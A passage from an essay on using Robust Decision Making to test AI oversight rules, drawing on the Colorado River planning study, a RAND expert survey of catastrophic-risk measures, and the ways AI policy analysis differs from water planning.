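Measuring RDM's effect on real outcomes would take far more cases than exist. Suppose RDM reduced the share of plans that fail from 30 to 20 per cent, which would be a large benefit. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 290 plans made with RDM and 290 made without it. They would also have to wait decades for many of the plans to succeed or fail.

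Independent evidence is even scarcer. Lempert, who helped to develop RDM, is a co-author of the fisheries experiment, the workshop report and the lake study. He also co-wrote *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015), which reports experiments and interviews about scenario discovery. Other researchers should repeat the tests, although his involvement doesn't make the results wrong, and few developers of planning methods test their methods at all.

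### The Colorado River

According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies* (2026), the Colorado River basin supplies water to about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland. The bureau, a federal agency, manages the river's two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead. Seven states share the American part of the basin. Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming make up most of the Upper Basin, while Arizona, California and Nevada make up most of the Lower Basin.

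The bureau and the states finished a study of the basin's future supply and demand in 2012. Raucher and colleagues describe how it used RDM. The analysts combined many possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how officials would operate the reservoirs after 2026, when the existing guidelines were due to expire. This gave 23,508 futures. They ran each future through the bureau's simulation of the river, first under current management and then with four packages of measures to save water or increase supply.

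The analysts looked for the conditions behind failures under current management, the same kind of search as the one for a box in the invented study of a testing rule. They described two main conditions, with flows in million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres).

| Failure | Conditions | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| The Upper Basin delivers too little water to the Lower Basin | Long-term flow more than 8% below the past century's average, and less than about 11 in the driest eight years | 87% of futures with both conditions had this failure |
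| Lake Mead falls too low | Long-term flow below 15, and less than 13 in the driest eight years | 86% of futures with this failure met these conditions |

The 87 per cent is a density and the 86 per cent is a coverage, so they can't be compared directly. The conditions for Lake Mead are more worrying because they require only below-average supply, whereas the Upper Basin fails only with a decline beyond anything in the historical record.

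The packages of measures were adaptive. The analysts chose signposts for six water delivery metrics, and the simulation added the next option on a package's list only when a signpost crossed its warning threshold. The analysts could then compare the cost of each of the four packages with the failures it prevented.

The bureau considered the method a success and reported that all seven states had accepted the framework. But it said it would need more outreach and support before the states accepted RDM as the main basis for decisions, because decisions about the river are so political. In 2015 the bureau and the states were still considering whether to explore the method further.

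For the rules after 2026, the bureau gave states, tribes and others an online tool to design their own ways of operating the reservoirs and test them against many possible river flows. The Water Resources Research Center's *Reclamation Releases Colorado River FEIS* (2026) reports that the parties still had no consensus on long-term guidelines when the bureau published its final environmental study on 31 July 2026.

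The Bureau of Reclamation (2026) described 26 years of unprecedented drought on the Colorado River and expected that year's snowpack to be the lowest on record. Longwell (2026) reported in *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River's next 10 years* that the two reservoirs had fallen to record lows. The 2012 study had already identified low river flow as the main danger.

The federal government then acted without an agreement. In August, the Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) set up a framework for operating the reservoirs from 2027 to 2036. The framework is adaptive, and officials will use it to develop the actual guidelines, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026). The guidelines in the Bureau's *Future Colorado River Operations* cover only 2027 and 2028. Longwell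 writes that the plan could lead to large cuts in the Lower Basin and more frequent negotiations.

The RDM analysis probably influenced which proposals people took seriously, but nobody has shown that it determined the choice of a ten-year framework with short-term guidelines. An RDM analyst might recommend such a framework, but a government whose states could not agree on a long-term deal would have had good reason to avoid fixing the details for ten years even without the analysis.

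The states' dispute limited the analysis more fundamentally, because RDM can show that the basin needs to use less water in most futures, but the states still have to decide who will use less. A plan might prevent most failures across the basin and still leave one state worse off in every future. That state would oppose the plan even if it accepted the modelling. Similarly, an AI oversight rule could benefit the public in nearly all futures but leave one developer worse off in all of them.

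The study is also a warning about how to model politics. It varied river flow in nearly 2,000 ways, but it considered only two outcomes for the guidelines after 2026, which depended on negotiation. In half of the 23,508 futures the old guidelines continued, and in the other half officials reverted to an earlier default. The government has since written new guidelines, so neither outcome quite matched what happened.

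### What exists for AI

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a completed study that uses a computer model to test AI oversight rules across thousands of possible futures. The existing work consists of introductions and proposals.

*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 and 2023, introduces these methods to AI governance researchers and explains how they could use simulations of society and technology. The second part sketches a model in which governments, companies and users pursue their own aims and react to each other. The sketch is explicitly preliminary and contains no results.

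A 2026 proposal for exploratory modelling is more practical. The plan is to build a free model that AI policy groups could adapt to test their own plans against tens of thousands of generated futures. A consultancy could adapt it for groups without the necessary skills. The proposal lists several risks, including that policy groups may be too busy to use the model. If they all used it, they might all make the same mistakes, whereas groups that plan separately are more likely to make different ones. Mengesha's Scenario Response Registry could supply such a model with scenarios.

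*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that even better-established industrial methods for finding and reducing risks, such as hazard analysis and safety engineering, have had comparatively limited use in frontier AI. It noted some recent attempts to adapt practices from nuclear power and aviation. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, so an analyst starting an RDM study would have to compile much of the list of uncertainties from scratch.

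### A RAND survey of 24 experts

RAND has used a different method, the Delphi study, to have experts compare rules for frontier AI. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, ran three rounds with 24 American experts on AI technology and policy in January and February 2025. The experts judged how desirable and feasible 11 categories of measures were for making an AI catastrophe less likely.

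The experts were not very hopeful about most categories of measures. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising included compulsory audits and safety standards, and government restrictions on who may do what. By the final round, the experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories, and they thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on measures that don't need the federal government, such as legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws.

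The experts made these judgements in early 2025, before the Illinois law, OpenAI's call for compulsory national rules and the 2026 elections, so their feasibility ratings reflect the coalitions of that time. The experts may still be right about federal law, since Congress has not passed a comprehensive one.

Ranking rules is also different from testing their robustness, because each expert combines all the futures they can think of into one judgement, using weights that nobody else can see. The two legislators' example shows how this can hide a robust rule. Suppose 16 of 24 experts expect slow growth in AI capabilities and eight expect fast growth, and each votes for the best rule for the future they expect. Reporting gets 16 votes and licensing gets eight. The reporting duty with a licensing trigger gets none, although its worst score is the highest of the three.

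A ranking doesn't show when a rule would fail, either. An expert may rate compulsory audits poorly because too few qualified auditors exist, because Congress won't pass the law, or because developers could hide important evidence. A legislature could fix the first problem by training auditors. An RDM analyst would model these conditions separately and see which causes most of the failures.

The survey is still a good source of inputs for such a study. An analyst could use the 11 categories as candidate rules, including the unpopular ones, because a strict rule may do well in the futures that most experts consider unlikely. The spread of the feasibility ratings could guide the range for a rule's chance of passing. The first-round ratings are probably better for this than the last, since experts who see each other's answers tend to converge, which would make the range too narrow. The analyst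 should widen even the first-round range, because 24 people from one country can share the same blind spots.

### Why AI is harder than water

Colorado River planners had about a century of flow measurements, while METR's record of AI time horizons goes back only to 2019. No one has measurements of how often AI catastrophes occur. An analyst can still choose a range for an unmeasured input, but that choice then influences the result more than any data does.

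Water agencies also have models they trust, whereas for AI the parties disagree about the model itself. A hydrologist can feed past rainfall into a model and compare the results with measured flow. Metropolitan connected RDM to planning models it had developed over decades, and one of its managers said that starting from scratch would have been extremely expensive and laborious. The Inland Empire planners rejected the climate probabilities but had no comparable objection to the model of their own water system.

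The speed of AI progress is another difficulty. The California agencies revise their water plans about every five years, so a two-year study can still be useful when it ends. At the two published growth rates, the tasks that AI can complete would become about 11 or 116 times as long in that time. An AI study would need to be small enough to repeat every few months, or concentrate on features of a rule that don't depend on the latest models, such as who may revise a trigger. One advantage of fast change is that an AI regulator could compare its signposts with events within a year or two and correct the model, whereas a water agency may wait 20 years to learn whether its plan was good.

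The most important difference from water planning may be that AI developers can influence much of the evidence as well as the politics. Water users respond to plans too, as the Colorado negotiations show, but they can't change how much snow falls. AI developers decide what to report, and they can train models to do well on a known test or move work to places the rule doesn't cover. An analyst who draws these responses at random from a range will underestimate the danger, because a company will look for the response that suits it best.

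Publishing the analysis can make this worse. Suppose a study finds that a testing rule usually fails when fewer than 40 per cent of developers support it. Legislators learn that they have to keep support from falling below that level, but opponents also learn how many companies they need to win over. The 2026 proposal raises a similar concern, that AI companies could use a public model to predict what policy groups will do and act before them. A regulator could keep its model secret, but then the other parties couldn't check its assumptions and would have little reason to accept its results.
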